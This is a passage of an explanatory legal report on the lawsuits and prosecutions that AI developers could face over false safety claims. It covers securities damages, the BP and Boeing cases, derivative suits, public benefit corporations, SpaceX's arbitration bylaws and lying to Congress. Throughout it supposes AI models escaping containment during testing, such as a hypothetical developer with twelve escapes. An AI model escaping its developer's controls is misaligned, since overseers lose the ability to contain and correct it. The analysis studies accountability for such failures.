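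Damages could shrink again if the shares recover. Congress capped them at the difference between what an investor paid and the average price over the 90 days after the truth came out. If that average is $97, an investor who paid $100 can recover at most $3.

| What the investors recover | Per share | For 200 million shares |
|---|---|---|
| The whole fall | $22 | $4.4 billion |
| After removing the market's fall | $20 | $4 billion |
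| After also removing the incident's own cost | $6 | $1.2 billion |
| If the 90-day average price is $97 | $3 | $600 million |

Someone who bought in April and sold in August would recover nothing, because they paid $6 too much and then sold for $6 too much.

The two sides would spend much of the lawsuit arguing over the split between $14 and $6, because both pieces of news arrived together. Experts can separate their effects more easily if the news arrives on different days. OpenAI announced the Hugging Face attack on 21 July 2026 and published its account of the earlier warnings on 26 August. If its shares had been trading, an expert could have compared the price changes on those two dates.

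Under Section 11, the company would have to prove how much of the fall had other causes. Suppose it had instead made the claim in its prospectus and sold 50 million shares at $100, and the buyers sued when the price was $78. Damages would start at the full $22 a share, or $1.1 billion. If the company proved that the market and the incident caused $16 of the fall, it would owe $300 million. If it could prove other causes for only $2 of the fall, it would owe $1 billion. Under Rule 10b-5, the investors would have to show which part of the fall the false claim caused, and they could recover nothing if they failed.

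### BP and the value of an understated risk

BP's investors tried to recover what the Deepwater Horizon disaster itself had cost them. On 20 April 2010 a blowout destroyed the drilling rig, and about five million barrels of oil flowed into the Gulf of Mexico over 87 days. The investors alleged that BP had exaggerated the safety reforms it made after an earlier refinery explosion. BP had said its new safety management system covered all its lines of business, without mentioning that the system would not govern rigs owned by contractors, such as Deepwater Horizon. The investors also relied on an oil-spill response plan that BP had filed with its regulator.

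Investors who had bought BP shares before the spill argued that BP had misled them into taking a bigger risk than they knew, and that it should compensate them for the fall in the share price that the disaster caused. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, upheld a decision not to let them sue as a class.

Higginbotham explained why with an example. Suppose the true risk of a major spill was 2%, but BP's statements implied 0.5%. A pension fund that never accepts a risk above 1% would not have bought the shares had it known, so it might fairly claim the whole fall in the share price. A fund that accepts more risk would still have bought them at a slightly lower price. Paying that fund for the whole fall would be a windfall, because it was willing to take the risk. The investors' damages model could not separate the two kinds of buyer, and asking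 each investor how much risk it would have accepted would defeat the purpose of a class action.

The court also thought the investors had undermined their own case on reliance. Courts presume reliance because investors are supposed to decide based on price, but these investors said they would have cared about the risk itself.

The ruling did not stop investors from suing individually, and the court recognised that even the bolder fund had overpaid. But the overpayment per share could be tiny. If the incident in the invented example costs $14 a share, and the company makes its yearly probability look like 0.5% when it is 2%, investors overvalue each share by 1.5% of $14, or 21 cents. Across 200 million shares, that is $42 million. This estimate is probably too low, because it counts only one year's risk and assumes that investors care only about the average loss. The investors' expert would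 point to the $6 fall instead, arguing that the news changed buyers' opinion of every future test and of the managers' honesty. Still, damages based on the original overpayment are smallest for the disasters that seem least likely, however terrible those disasters would be.

BP's later statements were easier to sue over. After the explosion, it allegedly kept to a public estimate of 5,000 barrels a day while its internal estimates were much higher. Investors who bought during the spill could argue that one false number had inflated the price they paid, and that the price fell as the truth emerged. The Fifth Circuit let them proceed as a class, and BP settled with them for $175 million in 2016. Troutman's *High Court Review Sought in Deepwater Horizon Securities Litigation* reports that the earlier buyers asked the U.S. Supreme Court to review the ruling against them, but that ruling still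 stands. An AI company may therefore face more legal risk over what it says in the week after an escape than over years of assurances before it.

Boeing's investors met a similar obstacle in July 2026. They had challenged 40 statements Boeing made between 2021 and 2024, such as "Safety dominates Boeing". In January 2024 a panel blew off a 737 MAX in flight, and the shares fell 8% on the next trading day. A judge allowed a class action, but the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Virginia and four nearby states, reversed that decision in *State of Rhode Island Office of the General Treasurer v. Boeing* (FindLaw).

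The investors had hired Chad Coffman, the economist who built the damages model in the BP case. This time he listed several methods he might use but did not commit to one. After the judge approved the class, Coffman concluded that the false statements had kept the price at least 9.58% too high throughout the three years. The appeals court called it speculation to assume that 40 different statements, on subjects from factory quality to whistleblower protection, all had exactly the same effect.

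Lawyers disagree about how far the ruling reaches. Debevoise's *Fourth Circuit Decision in Boeing* (2026) says that it at least prepares the way for a split between appeals courts. In *4th Circ. Boeing Class Cert. Ruling May Have Limited Reach*, which a law firm for investors hosts on its website, Kubota and Leopard (2026) argue that the ruling neither creates a split nor raises the standard. The investors have asked the Fourth Circuit to reconsider (Mealey's, *Investors Ask 4th Circuit To Reconsider Boeing Class Certification Decision*, 2026).

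The Fourth Circuit contrasted Boeing's case with a New York case about specific misstatements and a single disclosure that exposed them. A suit over the monitoring claim would look more like the New York case, while one over a developer's whole record of safety promises would look more like Boeing's. A company might also try to keep investors from forming a class, as SpaceX has done in terms that Law360's *SpaceX May Not Escape Shareholder Suits' Orbit So Easily* calls novel and untested.

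### What AI lawsuits have been about

Investors filed 15 AI-related class actions in the first half of 2026, almost as many as the 16 in all of 2025, according to Cornerstone Research, which compiles its figures with Stanford Law School. These suits were only 13% of the total, excluding merger suits, but the companies involved accounted for 73% of the market value lost when the alleged truth came out. That figure includes losses from all causes, so it is a poor measure of damages. In Bloomberg Law's *Big Stock Drops, AI Shape Trends in 2026 Investor Class Actions* (2026), Stanford's Joseph Grundfest attributes the imbalance to "a small number of high-impact matters".

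CRA's *AI-related securities litigation* (2026) sorted 87 suits filed between 2021 and March 2026 into eight overlapping categories, none of them for safety. Investors complained about demand for AI products or the revenue from them in 67 suits, AI washing in 37, limitations or failures of the technology in 25, and risk disclosures in 24.

A few suits come close. *Trends in AI-Related Securities Class Actions Through 2025* (Shah, Riper and Nasta, 2026) describes one against General Motors over its Cruise self-driving cars. The judge dismissed some of the claims as puffery but let investors pursue an allegation that Cruise had misrepresented how much human oversight the cars needed. Another suit concerned Evolv, whose AI security scanners allegedly missed certain weapons. In both, investors alleged that a product did not work as safely as the company had said. None of the suits in these surveys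 concerns how a frontier developer contains its models during testing.

The largest AI-related settlement that Shah and colleagues found was also partly about safety. TuSimple, which developed self-driving trucks, paid $189 million after investors alleged, among other things, that it had overstated its commitment to safety while rushing its road tests to beat competitors. That payment was more than two-thirds of the total from the eight settlements in the survey. The median settlement was about $4.1 million, compared with nearly $13 million for securities class actions generally.

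The evidence on dismissals is mixed. Shah and colleagues cite an analysis of nine early rulings between 2023 and mid-2025, in which judges dismissed at least part of every case. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Related Securities Suits Will Surge With Market Enthusiasm* says that courts dismiss AI suits less often than other securities suits and that more of them settle. Both findings could be right, because a partly dismissed suit can still settle. So few cases have finished that neither finding reliably predicts how a judge would treat a safety claim. Across all securities class actions, Cooley's *Securities Class Action Trends* (2026) reports that settlements grew in number and value in the first half of 2026, while dismissals fell slightly.

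Hardly any securities class actions reach a jury. Cornerstone Research counted three verdicts in the first half of 2026, an unusually high number. One jury found Elon Musk liable for misleading statements about fake accounts on Twitter, and the other two cleared the defendants.

### Who pays, and does it deter anyone?

Many scholars object that shareholders in these cases are largely paying themselves. If the invented company pays its investors $1.2 billion, each of its 1 billion shares loses $1.20 in value. Someone who bought during the six months receives $6 a share, or $4.80 after that loss. Someone who bought before March and never sold receives nothing and loses the $1.20, on top of the $22 a share they had already lost. A large index fund probably belongs to both groups, so the suit largely pays the fund with its own money, minus the lawyers' share.

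Insurance that companies buy for their directors and officers often covers much of a settlement, so even less of the cost falls on the people who made the statement. Black, Cheffins and Klausner found in 2006 that outside directors had paid from their own pockets in only 13 cases over 25 years. John Coffee, a law professor at Columbia, argued the same year that suits would deter fraud better if they made the responsible individuals pay instead of the company.

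Investors' damages do not include harm to the public. The payments firm and its customers would get none of the $1.2 billion and would have to bring their own cases. If an escape caused enormous damage that the company never had to pay for, its share price might barely move, and investors would have little to claim. If a catastrophe bankrupted the company, shareholders' fraud claims would rank behind those of ordinary creditors, so there might be nothing left for shareholders.

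The suits also come late, and a company that lies about monitoring but never has a serious incident will probably never be sued. Suppose the invented company thinks it has a one in ten chance of exposure and expects that, if exposed, it would settle for a tenth of the $1.2 billion. Its expected cost is $12 million, while the lie keeps its market value $6 billion higher.

Executives are unlikely to consider only the money, since a lawsuit can also damage their reputations, lose them their jobs and subject them to many days of questioning. Some research suggests that the threat of legal action changes behaviour. Houston, Lin, Liu and Wei (2019) studied three legal changes that made shareholder suits easier or harder to bring. Companies published more earnings forecasts when their risk of being sued rose and fewer when it fell, and the change was mainly in forecasts of bad news. Jennings, Kedia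 and Rajgopal (2011) found that after the SEC or investors took action against one company, others in its industry became less aggressive in their accounting.

Both studies are about financial reporting, where auditors check the numbers every year and a false one is likely to surface. Nobody audits a developer's test logs for its shareholders, so an executive could reasonably expect a false safety claim to go undetected longer. But private suits matter more when the government brings fewer cases. Shah and colleagues quote former SEC officials who called such suits a "necessary supplement" to the agency's work.

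Section 11 also gives underwriters and directors a reason to check a safety claim before anything goes wrong, because they can avoid liability only if they have investigated. A bank selling a developer's shares should therefore want to know who watches the developer's tests and whether the bank can see the record of alerts. A banker who asked about the monitoring claim would have a good chance of getting it removed from the prospectus. If the company repeats the claim in a blog post six months later, there may be no banker with a reason to check it.

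## Which shareholders can sue, and can a company stop them?

A company's directors must keep asking questions about safety after an offering is over, even though its bankers can stop. If directors fail to oversee the company's main risks, shareholders can bring a derivative suit, a suit in the company's name against its own directors or officers. Any recovery goes to the company. The shareholders do not have to show that anyone bought shares at an inflated price, and they can challenge the safety failure itself as well as false statements about it. Some companies have made such suits almost impossible to file.

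### What directors must oversee

Most large American companies, including Alphabet, Anthropic and OpenAI, incorporate in Delaware, so Delaware's courts largely define their directors' duties. One is the duty of oversight, called the Caremark duty after a healthcare company that paid about $250 million in the 1990s over illegal payments to doctors. Directors breach it if they make no real effort to set up a system for reporting risks to the board, or if they have such a system and consciously ignore its warnings.

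In either case the shareholder must prove bad faith, meaning that the directors knew they were not doing their job. The judge in the 1996 case called this "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" to win on. The claim also belongs to the company, so its board normally decides whether to sue. Before the case can proceed, a shareholder must persuade the judge that at least half of the directors could not make that decision impartially, for example because they would probably be liable themselves.

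For two decades before *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), these suits nearly always failed. That case concerned Blue Bell, a Texas company that made only ice cream, whose products caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people. Managers had received repeated reports of contamination, but the board had no committee for food safety, no schedule for discussing it and no rule requiring managers to report on it. Blue Bell replied that it had followed food regulations and that inspectors visited its plants. The Delaware Supreme Court let the suit continue because the directors had made no effort of their own to monitor a risk that was "mission critical" to the business.

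Boeing's directors lost on the same reasoning in 2021. Shareholders alleged that the board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety and did not regularly discuss safety before the 737 MAX crashes. A director had told newspapers that the board met very quickly after the first crash, which the shareholders said was untrue. Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn treated the board's public boasts about oversight as evidence that the directors knew what they should have been doing. A false safety claim can therefore help prove bad faith, even if no investor relied on it.

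The directors settled for $237.5 million, more than the SEC later obtained from Boeing and its former chief executive combined. Insurers paid the money to Boeing, not to the families of those killed in the crashes. Boeing also agreed to appoint a director with experience in aviation safety and to create an ombudsman's office for employees' concerns.

The shareholders had strong evidence because Delaware law lets investors inspect some company records before they sue, and Boeing gave them more than 600,000 pages. Investors suing under Rule 10b-5 usually have nothing comparable when a judge first considers their complaint. Delaware narrowed this right in 2025, mostly to formal documents such as minutes and board papers. These records would still show whether an AI company's directors had ever discussed escapes from its tests, but investors would be less likely to get engineers' emails.

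Shareholders might be able to use the Caremark rule against an AI developer, since controlling its models is at least as central to Anthropic's business as safe ice cream was to Blue Bell's. But directors can satisfy the rule with a committee that meets regularly and reads reports, even if it makes poor decisions. Blue Bell and Boeing also worked under detailed safety regulations, which AI developers mostly do not. In 2022, a Delaware judge dismissed a suit by SolarWinds' shareholders against its directors over the hack of its software. He found the board's oversight poor, but the shareholders had not shown that the company broke the law or that the directors acted in bad faith.

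California's SB 53 makes such a suit somewhat easier, because it forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk. Directors who learned that their company was breaking that law and did nothing would be in a much worse position than SolarWinds' directors. Under a 2023 ruling about McDonald's, senior officers also have a duty of oversight within their own areas, so a head of safety who kept the board from learning of repeated escapes could be sued too.

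### The suit against Alphabet's board

On 11 November 2026, shareholder Phil Rosen filed a derivative suit in federal court in San Jose against 13 Alphabet directors and officers, including Sundar Pichai, Larry Page and Sergey Brin. According to Law360's *Alphabet Board Accused Of Ignoring 'Blazing Red' AI Flags*, the suit accuses them of ignoring signs that Google was misleading the public and training its models unlawfully, which had led to a "tidal wave of litigation".

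Rosen's complaint concerns copyright and biometric privacy, not safety risks such as a model escaping its sandbox or helping someone build a weapon. According to Bot Mutiny's *Alphabet Shareholder Sues Pichai, Page, Brin and Board Over AI Training* (2026), Rosen alleges that Google trained its models on pirated books, images and music, and took voiceprints from hundreds of thousands of hours of recorded speech. The defendants had not yet responded when Bot Mutiny reported on the complaint.

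Rosen's choice of subject makes legal sense. Directors of a Delaware company may not knowingly have it break the law, even if doing so is profitable, and Rosen can accuse Google of breaking specific rules in copyright and biometric laws. He can also point to existing lawsuits as warnings that the board must have seen. A shareholder worried about catastrophic risk would have fewer laws to cite and, before a disaster, little damage to show.

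The suit also ties these undisclosed risks to $169.6 billion of share buybacks (Rijo, 2026, *Alphabet investor sues Pichai and 12 others over Google's AI training data*). The usual theory in such cases is that when insiders hide bad news during a buyback, the company overpays for its own shares and is therefore a victim of the deception. Shareholders could apply that theory to a developer's false monitoring claim if the developer bought back shares while the claim was keeping the share price up.

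Other recent suits also concern commercial or copyright problems. Law360's *Apple Hit With Derivative Suit Over AI Copyright Infringement* describes a similar action against Apple's executives and directors. Law360's *Alphabet Hit With Investor Suit Over Gemini Release Lag* describes an investor's proposed class action, which alleges that Pichai implied a new model was on schedule when its training results were disappointing.

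### What a public benefit corporation adds

Anthropic and OpenAI are public benefit corporations (PBCs), so their directors must balance the interests of shareholders, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the company's public purpose. A PBC director therefore has more freedom to delay a profitable model for the public's sake than a director of an ordinary company, who would need to argue that the delay would eventually benefit shareholders.

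Under Delaware law, only shareholders can enforce this duty, not the people affected. The shareholders who sue must together hold at least 2% of the company's shares or, if it is listed on a stock exchange, $2 million worth of shares if that is less. Listing therefore lowered Anthropic's threshold from $30 billion, which is 2% of its $1.5 trillion offering valuation, to $2 million. Its finance chief, Krishna Rao, reported selling shares for around $90 each on 27 November (Rao, 2026, *SEC Form 4*). At that price, the threshold is about 22,000 shares, which a small pension fund or a wealthy individual could buy.

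OpenAI became a PBC in October 2025, according to Fortune (2026). It has no listed shares, so the full 2% threshold applies. Investors valued the company at $500 billion that month, which made a 2% stake worth $10 billion. The OpenAI Foundation, Microsoft and SoftBank hold more than enough, but hardly any other shareholder does.

A shareholder with enough shares would still find it hard to win. The directors win if they were informed and had no conflict of interest, unless no person of sound judgement would have approved their decision. Failing to balance competing interests properly does not count as bad faith or disloyalty unless the company's charter says it does, which largely protects directors from damages. A shareholder might obtain a court order stopping a reckless release, but suing over the balancing duty would be a roundabout way to punish a false statement about monitoring.

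State officials have a stronger position at OpenAI. Before restructuring, OpenAI promised the attorneys general of Delaware and California that its directors would consider only its mission, not shareholders' profits, on safety and security questions. Ordinary shareholders were not parties to that promise. Elon Musk, an early donor, sued to hold OpenAI to its original mission, but a federal jury ruled against him in May 2026.

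### What Anthropic's trust can enforce

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can generally remove the board majority that it elects, a power that shareholders with $2 million do not have. If the trustees found that the monitoring claim was false, they could replace those directors without proving scienter, loss or materiality. They would not need to go to court, so they could act within days.

But the Trust can act on the company's statements only through the directors it chooses, who could order a correction or dismiss an executive. Its shares carry no right to profits and generally no vote on matters other than choosing directors. It cannot win damages for investors. It is doubtful that the Trust could sue over the balancing duty, because its special shares do not trade and it would be hard to show they are worth $2 million.

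Other groups can limit the Trust. The seven co-founders control a special share with 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters, including the election of the remaining directors. Mowshowitz reads the registration statement as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trustees. He thinks the Trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

As Anthropic described the trust agreement while it was private, if the trustees break the Trust's rules, the company can enforce the agreement, and so can groups of shareholders who have held a large enough stake for long enough, but members of the public cannot.

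*AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, by the Harvard law professor Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter, examines companies that give such guardians power over investors. Fortune counts only three: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic. The arrangement at Ben & Jerry's ended in failure, and OpenAI briefly lost its chief executive. Fried argues that turning OpenAI into a PBC did not solve the underlying problem. Investors may reasonably dislike a body that can override them, but for safety claims the more immediate weakness is that trustees can act only on what they know. Anthropic describes the Trust's powers on the cover of its prospectus, and nothing there gives the trustees their own inspectors.

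### How SpaceX restricts shareholder suits

Musk's SpaceX, which moved its incorporation from Delaware to Texas in 2024, took a very different approach before it listed in June 2026. Its bylaws, the internal rules that bind shareholders, dictate where they can sue and bar them from suing together. These rules would apply to false safety claims about Grok as well as to those about rockets.

Almost every dispute between shareholders and the company or its directors must start in the Texas Business Court, a state court that began hearing cases in 2024. If a court rules that a dispute does not belong there and no further appeal is possible, the shareholder must take it to binding arbitration, in which private arbitrators decide the case. If arbitration is unavailable, the dispute goes to the federal court in Houston, or to the state courts of the surrounding county if the federal court lacks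 jurisdiction. Consumer Finance Monitor, a blog by the law firm Ballard Spahr, ranks the scheme among the most comprehensive that any major company has adopted when going public.

The effect depends on the type of claim. Only federal courts can hear suits under Rule 10b-5, so the Texas Business Court must turn them away, and they go to arbitration. State courts can hear Section 11 claims, so those stay in the Business Court. In Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX Maps Texas Strategy to Dodge Securities Class Actions* (2026), the law professor Mohsen Manesh thinks this division is deliberate. By sending fraud claims to a court that cannot hear them, SpaceX moves them into arbitration through what looks like an ordinary choice of court.

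An investor with a fraud claim must therefore start by filing a case that is bound to fail. Deminor's *How SpaceX’s IPO Locks the Courthouse Door on Shareholders* cites the law professor Ann Lipton. She notes that SpaceX calls it "unsettled" whether the Texas court could hear such claims, although federal appeals courts have consistently held that it could not. Deminor funds shareholder lawsuits, so it has an interest in investors being able to sue.

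Shareholders give up the right to a jury and may not bring a class action in any of these places, though SpaceX can choose to combine their cases. If more than three similar claims reach arbitration within three years, the rest must wait until the first is finished, and SpaceX and each shareholder then split the arbitration fees equally.

Suppose SpaceX made the monitoring claim and it inflated the share price by $6, as in the earlier example. Someone who bought 500 shares has lost $3,000. A class action could include that loss at almost no cost to them, but no sensible person would pay a lawyer and half of an arbitrator's fees to recover it alone. A pension fund with two million shares has lost $12 million and might go ahead. SpaceX would then face claims from the largest investors but avoid most others.

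Arbitration under these bylaws would otherwise resemble a federal trial. The arbitrators must apply the usual strict standard for fraud complaints, follow Texas rules of evidence and give written reasons, and a court can overturn an award for legal error. Manesh calls the arrangement "an elaborately engineered class-action waiver". It also has a drawback for SpaceX, because one award does not bind other investors, whereas a class settlement ends nearly all claims at once. Law360 reports that lawyers predict the company could face an impractical number of separate arbitrations.

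SpaceX's bylaws allow derivative suits only by holders of at least 3% of the shares. Manesh values that stake at about $37 billion, using a company valuation of $1.25 trillion. At the offering price it was worth about $53 billion. Officials of three large public pension systems thought that probably only Musk could meet the requirement, and he would be the most likely defendant. Rosen could sue Alphabet's directors without owning any minimum percentage of the company, but at SpaceX the 3% requirement would block his suit before he could argue about what the directors knew.

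Shareholders cannot easily vote the leadership out either. Musk controls most of the votes, and only holders of a class of shares he controls can remove him as chief executive. The Council of Institutional Investors (CII), an association of large investors, objected to the unequal voting rights three days before trading began. CII (2026) maintains that boards remain accountable when each share has one vote.

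### Why the SEC let it go ahead

For decades the SEC's staff would have stopped such an offering. They thought forcing investors into arbitration conflicted with federal securities laws, which void any agreement to give up those laws' protections. At least twice, the staff refused for this reason to declare a company's registration statement effective.

On 17 September 2025 the SEC voted 3 to 1 to reverse that position. The Federal Arbitration Act of 1925 generally requires courts to enforce arbitration agreements, and the SEC's view is that securities laws do not override it, as Bell, Ben-Tzur and colleagues explain in *SEC Weighs in on Mandatory Arbitration Provisions*. The staff will now check only whether a company has adequately disclosed the arbitration requirement. The new policy also covers already-public companies that want to change their bylaws.

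The SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, said the agency was not endorsing these terms or deciding whether courts should enforce them. Commissioner Caroline Crenshaw voted against the policy, objecting that arbitration is private, has no jury, offers little chance of appeal and usually costs an individual shareholder more than joining a class action. SpaceX's bylaws address her objection about appeals, at least on paper, but not the others. Private hearings could also keep evidence about a developer's testing from the public, even when the investor wins.

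Texas had changed its own law a few months earlier. *SpaceX and the New Geography of Corporate Governance* (Chatman, 2026) describes Senate Bill 29, which lets certain companies set the 3% threshold, waive juries and choose a Texas court. It also strengthens the legal presumption that directors acted properly and narrows shareholders' right to inspect records. The limit on inspecting records could matter as much as the threshold, because internal records made the Boeing case possible. By March 2026 a federal court had upheld the ownership threshold.

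Delaware law, by contrast, protects shareholders' ability to bring claims about a company's internal affairs in the state's courts, and a 2025 amendment extended similar protection to some other claims. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Rebuttal to “Delaware Law Permits Companies to Adopt Mandatory Arbitration Clauses”* argues that the amendment rules out charters and bylaws that permit only arbitration, and that Delaware's corporate lawyers agree. The article it responds to argues that Delaware law permits such provisions. A company could also argue that the Federal Arbitration Act overrides Delaware's law, as it has overridden other state laws hostile to arbitration.

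### Will courts enforce SpaceX's bylaws?

SpaceX's strongest support comes from the U.S. Supreme Court, which has repeatedly enforced arbitration agreements that ban class actions, even when an individual claim would cost more to bring than the claimant could recover. Since the late 1980s, the Court has also let brokers require customers to arbitrate securities claims. Courts often treat bylaws as a contract between a company and its investors, even though shareholders do not sign them. In the policy statement, the SEC cited rulings suggesting that a signature is unnecessary.

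Chatman argues that securities law is mainly meant to inform investors, not to protect them from a bad bargain. SpaceX disclosed its terms before anyone bought shares in the offering, so investors who disliked them could refuse to buy or demand a lower price. In her view, those who think such terms are unacceptable even after full disclosure should openly ask for rules that ban them.

She accepts that this choice is not always real. Once a company joins a major share index, funds that track the index have to hold it, and people saving for retirement may become shareholders without knowing it. In a joint letter, New York State, New York City and California's largest public pension fund called SpaceX's governance plans "novel and extreme". SpaceX went ahead even though these investors have the money and lawyers to negotiate.

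Section 11 claims never go to arbitration, so SpaceX cannot rely on the Federal Arbitration Act to defend its ban on class actions over the prospectus. Consumer Finance Monitor found very little case law on such bans, and the few courts that have considered one disagree with each other. Investors could argue that the ban makes them waive Securities Act rights, which the act forbids, or that it is too unfair to enforce as a contract.

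SpaceX also took a risk by choosing the Texas Arbitration Act instead of the federal one. Texas law lets the parties agree to a full appeal from an arbitrator's decision, but the Supreme Court has held that the federal act does not. If federal law applies to fraud claims, SpaceX may lose the right to appeal that made arbitration safer for it, though that would not bring class actions back. The ban therefore has a good chance of surviving for a false statement on xAI's website or in an annual report, but it looks weaker for one in the prospectus.

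The lawyers Law360 consulted were certain that investors would challenge the bylaws, but no court appears to have ruled on them in the six months since the listing. Without a large loss to recover, investors have had little reason to pay for a test case.

### Did Anthropic follow SpaceX?

Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic, OpenAI Pushed to Stay in Delaware* (2026) reports that in June investors, including New York State's retirement fund, urged both companies not to copy SpaceX's move to Texas. Anthropic went public as a Delaware company, so it cannot use the Texas law on 3% thresholds, and under the usual reading of Delaware law it cannot force shareholders to arbitrate their claims.

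The cover of its prospectus describes five classes of shares and the powers of the Trust, but does not mention arbitration or a ban on class actions. Companies usually describe limits on lawsuits further inside, so the prospectus may still contain either one. A ban on class actions that did not also require arbitration would be at least as legally uncertain in Delaware as in Texas.

Delaware does permit a milder restriction. WSGR, a law firm that worked on Anthropic's offering, explains that a company may require investors to bring Section 11 suits in federal court. Plaintiffs generally prefer state court, but they can still sue as a class in federal court. OpenAI has not yet published the terms on which it would list, and it could still move to another state first.

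The table assumes that courts enforce SpaceX's bylaws as written, and shows the position of Anthropic and OpenAI under Delaware's default rules.

| Company | Rule 10b-5 | Section 11 | Derivative suit against directors | Suit over the PBC duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | Class actions open | Open only for newly registered securities | Open, with no minimum stake | None, because it is not a PBC |
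| SpaceX (xAI) | Individual arbitration only | Individual suits in the Texas Business Court; the class-action ban is more open to challenge | Holders of at least 3% | None, because it is not a PBC |
| Anthropic | Class actions open | Class actions open to buyers who can trace their shares to the offering | Open, with no minimum stake | Holders of shares worth $2 million |
| OpenAI | Open to buyers of its private shares, but a class action would be difficult | None until it sells registered shares | Open to existing shareholders, with no minimum stake | Holders of at least 2% |

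## What does an executive risk by misleading Congress?

SpaceX's bylaws may stop most of its shareholders from suing, but they would not protect an executive from prosecution for lying to Congress. The crime carries up to five years in prison, and prosecutors do not have to show that anyone bought shares or lost money. But they have convicted very few people of it, for reasons that apply especially to claims about AI safety.

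### Three crimes

| Crime | What prosecutors must prove | Is an oath needed? | Maximum prison term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perjury (18 U.S.C. 1621) | The witness wilfully made a false, material statement that they did not believe | Yes, or a signed declaration under penalty of perjury | Five years |
| False statements (18 U.S.C. 1001) | The person knowingly and wilfully made a materially false statement, used a document they knew contained one, or hid a material fact by a trick or scheme | No | Five years, or eight in terrorism cases |
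| Obstruction of Congress (18 U.S.C. 1505) | The person corruptly obstructed an inquiry by either House or a committee, or tried to | No | Five years, or eight in terrorism cases |

A court can also fine an individual up to $250,000 and a company up to $500,000, or twice the gain or loss from the crime if that is more. The Congressional Research Service's *False Statements and Perjury* (2024) notes that companies have been convicted of making false statements, but rarely if ever of perjury.

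An honest mistake is not a crime under any of these laws. Under the false-statements law, someone who deliberately avoids learning the truth counts as knowing it, but someone who is merely careless does not.

The false-statements law covers only some of what people tell Congress. Under the U.S. Code's *Statements or entries generally*, it applies only to administrative matters, such as procurement, and to an "investigation or review" under the authority of a committee, subcommittee, commission or office of Congress. It can cover a letter, written answers that a witness sends after a hearing, or an unsworn briefing for a committee's staff. In 2018 Donald Trump's former lawyer Michael Cohen pleaded guilty to making false statements in a letter to two intelligence committees about a planned tower in Moscow.

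The law against false statements to Congress probably does not cover a letter to members who are acting on their own. In July 2024 five senators wrote to Sam Altman with questions about safety at OpenAI, and the company's chief strategy officer answered in writing. The senators had not written on behalf of a committee, so a lie in that answer probably would not have broken this law.

Hiding a fact is a crime under section 1001 only if the person had a legal duty to disclose it. In 2020 the federal appeals court in Washington overturned a congressional aide's conviction for concealment because he had no legal duty to disclose information to the ethics office that was investigating. A company that leaves incidents out of its reply to a voluntary request is therefore fairly safe, as long as what it does say is true.

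The obstruction law may go further and cover a deceptive answer that is literally true. Congress has defined "corruptly" in that law as acting with an improper purpose, which includes making a "misleading" statement or withholding documents. Prosecutors would still have to prove the improper purpose.

### Literally true answers

The leading case on evasive witnesses involved Samuel Bronston, a film producer whose company had gone bankrupt. At a hearing in 1966, a creditor's lawyer asked him under oath whether he had any Swiss bank accounts, and he truthfully said no. The lawyer then asked whether he had ever had one. Bronston replied that "the company had an account there for about six months, in Zurich". That was also true, but Bronston himself had held a Swiss account for about five years.

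A jury convicted Bronston of perjury, and in 1973 the Supreme Court unanimously reversed the conviction. Chief Justice Burger accepted that Bronston's answers might have been "shrewdly calculated to evade". But the Court held that the perjury law covers what witnesses state, not what their words imply, and that the lawyer should have noticed the evasion and asked again. Appeals courts have generally allowed the same defence under the false-statements law.

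This is nearly the opposite of the rule in securities law, where a half-truth can be fraud. Burger explained in a footnote that sellers choose which facts to present, whereas a witness's questioner largely controls what comes out. A developer that reports only two of its twelve escapes misleads its investors, but if a senator asks its chief executive whether the company has fixed any escapes, answering "yes, two" is probably not perjury.

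Congressional hearings are badly suited to the precise questioning Burger had in mind. Members usually have about five minutes each, and many spend part of it making a speech. Farella Braun + Martel's *Catch-1001*, a law firm's commentary on recent hearings, points out that there are no rules of evidence and no judge to stop a misleading question. The firm worries that prosecutors may pick apart one imprecise phrase from an honest witness. But vague questions also help dishonest witnesses, because it is hard to prove that an answer is false when the question was ambiguous.

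### The tobacco executives

On 14 April 1994, the heads of seven American tobacco companies testified under oath before a House subcommittee. Representative Ron Wyden asked each of them whether he believed nicotine was not addictive. William Campbell of Philip Morris answered, "I believe nicotine is not addictive, yes." The others gave similar answers. James Johnston of R.J. Reynolds said cigarettes did not meet the "classic definition" of addiction because they did not intoxicate people.

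Within weeks, newspapers reported on internal documents from one of the companies, Brown & Williamson. In 1963 its general counsel had written that nicotine was addictive and that the company was in the business of selling it. A congressman sent the Justice Department a long memorandum arguing for prosecution. The department investigated for several years but never charged any of the seven with perjury.

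Wyden had asked about their beliefs, so prosecutors would have had to prove what each man privately thought. A lawyer's memo from 31 years earlier was weak evidence of that. The executives could also point to a real dispute over definitions, since the Surgeon General had called smoking a habit and not an addiction in 1964, and changed that view only in 1988.

The government did better in a civil case. It sued the companies in 1999, and in 2006 a federal judge found that they had deceived the public for decades, including about addiction. The civil case required a lower standard of proof, and the government could use evidence of what the companies had known and said over many years.

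An AI executive who tells Congress "I believe our models are safe" would have much the same protection, because researchers disagree about what "safe" and "aligned" mean at least as much as doctors once disagreed about "addiction". Forecasts carry even less legal risk, since they can be honest and still turn out wrong.

### Six convictions in sixty years

In 2007, the lawyer P.J. Meitl reported that courts had convicted only six people of perjury or related charges in relation to Congress in the previous sixty years. The Daily Signal's *Before Fauci, Here Are 8 Others Accused of Lying to Congress* quotes this count, which is the best-known one.

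There have been a few more convictions since. The Nation's *Lying to Congress* describes the guilty plea of Stephen Griles, a former deputy head of the Interior Department who had misled a Senate committee about his ties to a corrupt lobbyist. The baseball player Miguel Tejada pleaded guilty in 2009 to a lesser charge, after withholding information about drug use from a House committee's staff. Cohen's plea followed in 2018. In 2019 a jury convicted Trump's associate Roger Stone of lying to a House committee and obstructing its inquiry, but Trump commuted his sentence and later pardoned him.

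Prosecutors sometimes lose these cases. According to the legal commentary site Verdict (2013), the government spent several million dollars pursuing another baseball player, Roger Clemens, over his denials of steroid use. His first trial ended in a mistrial and his second in an acquittal.

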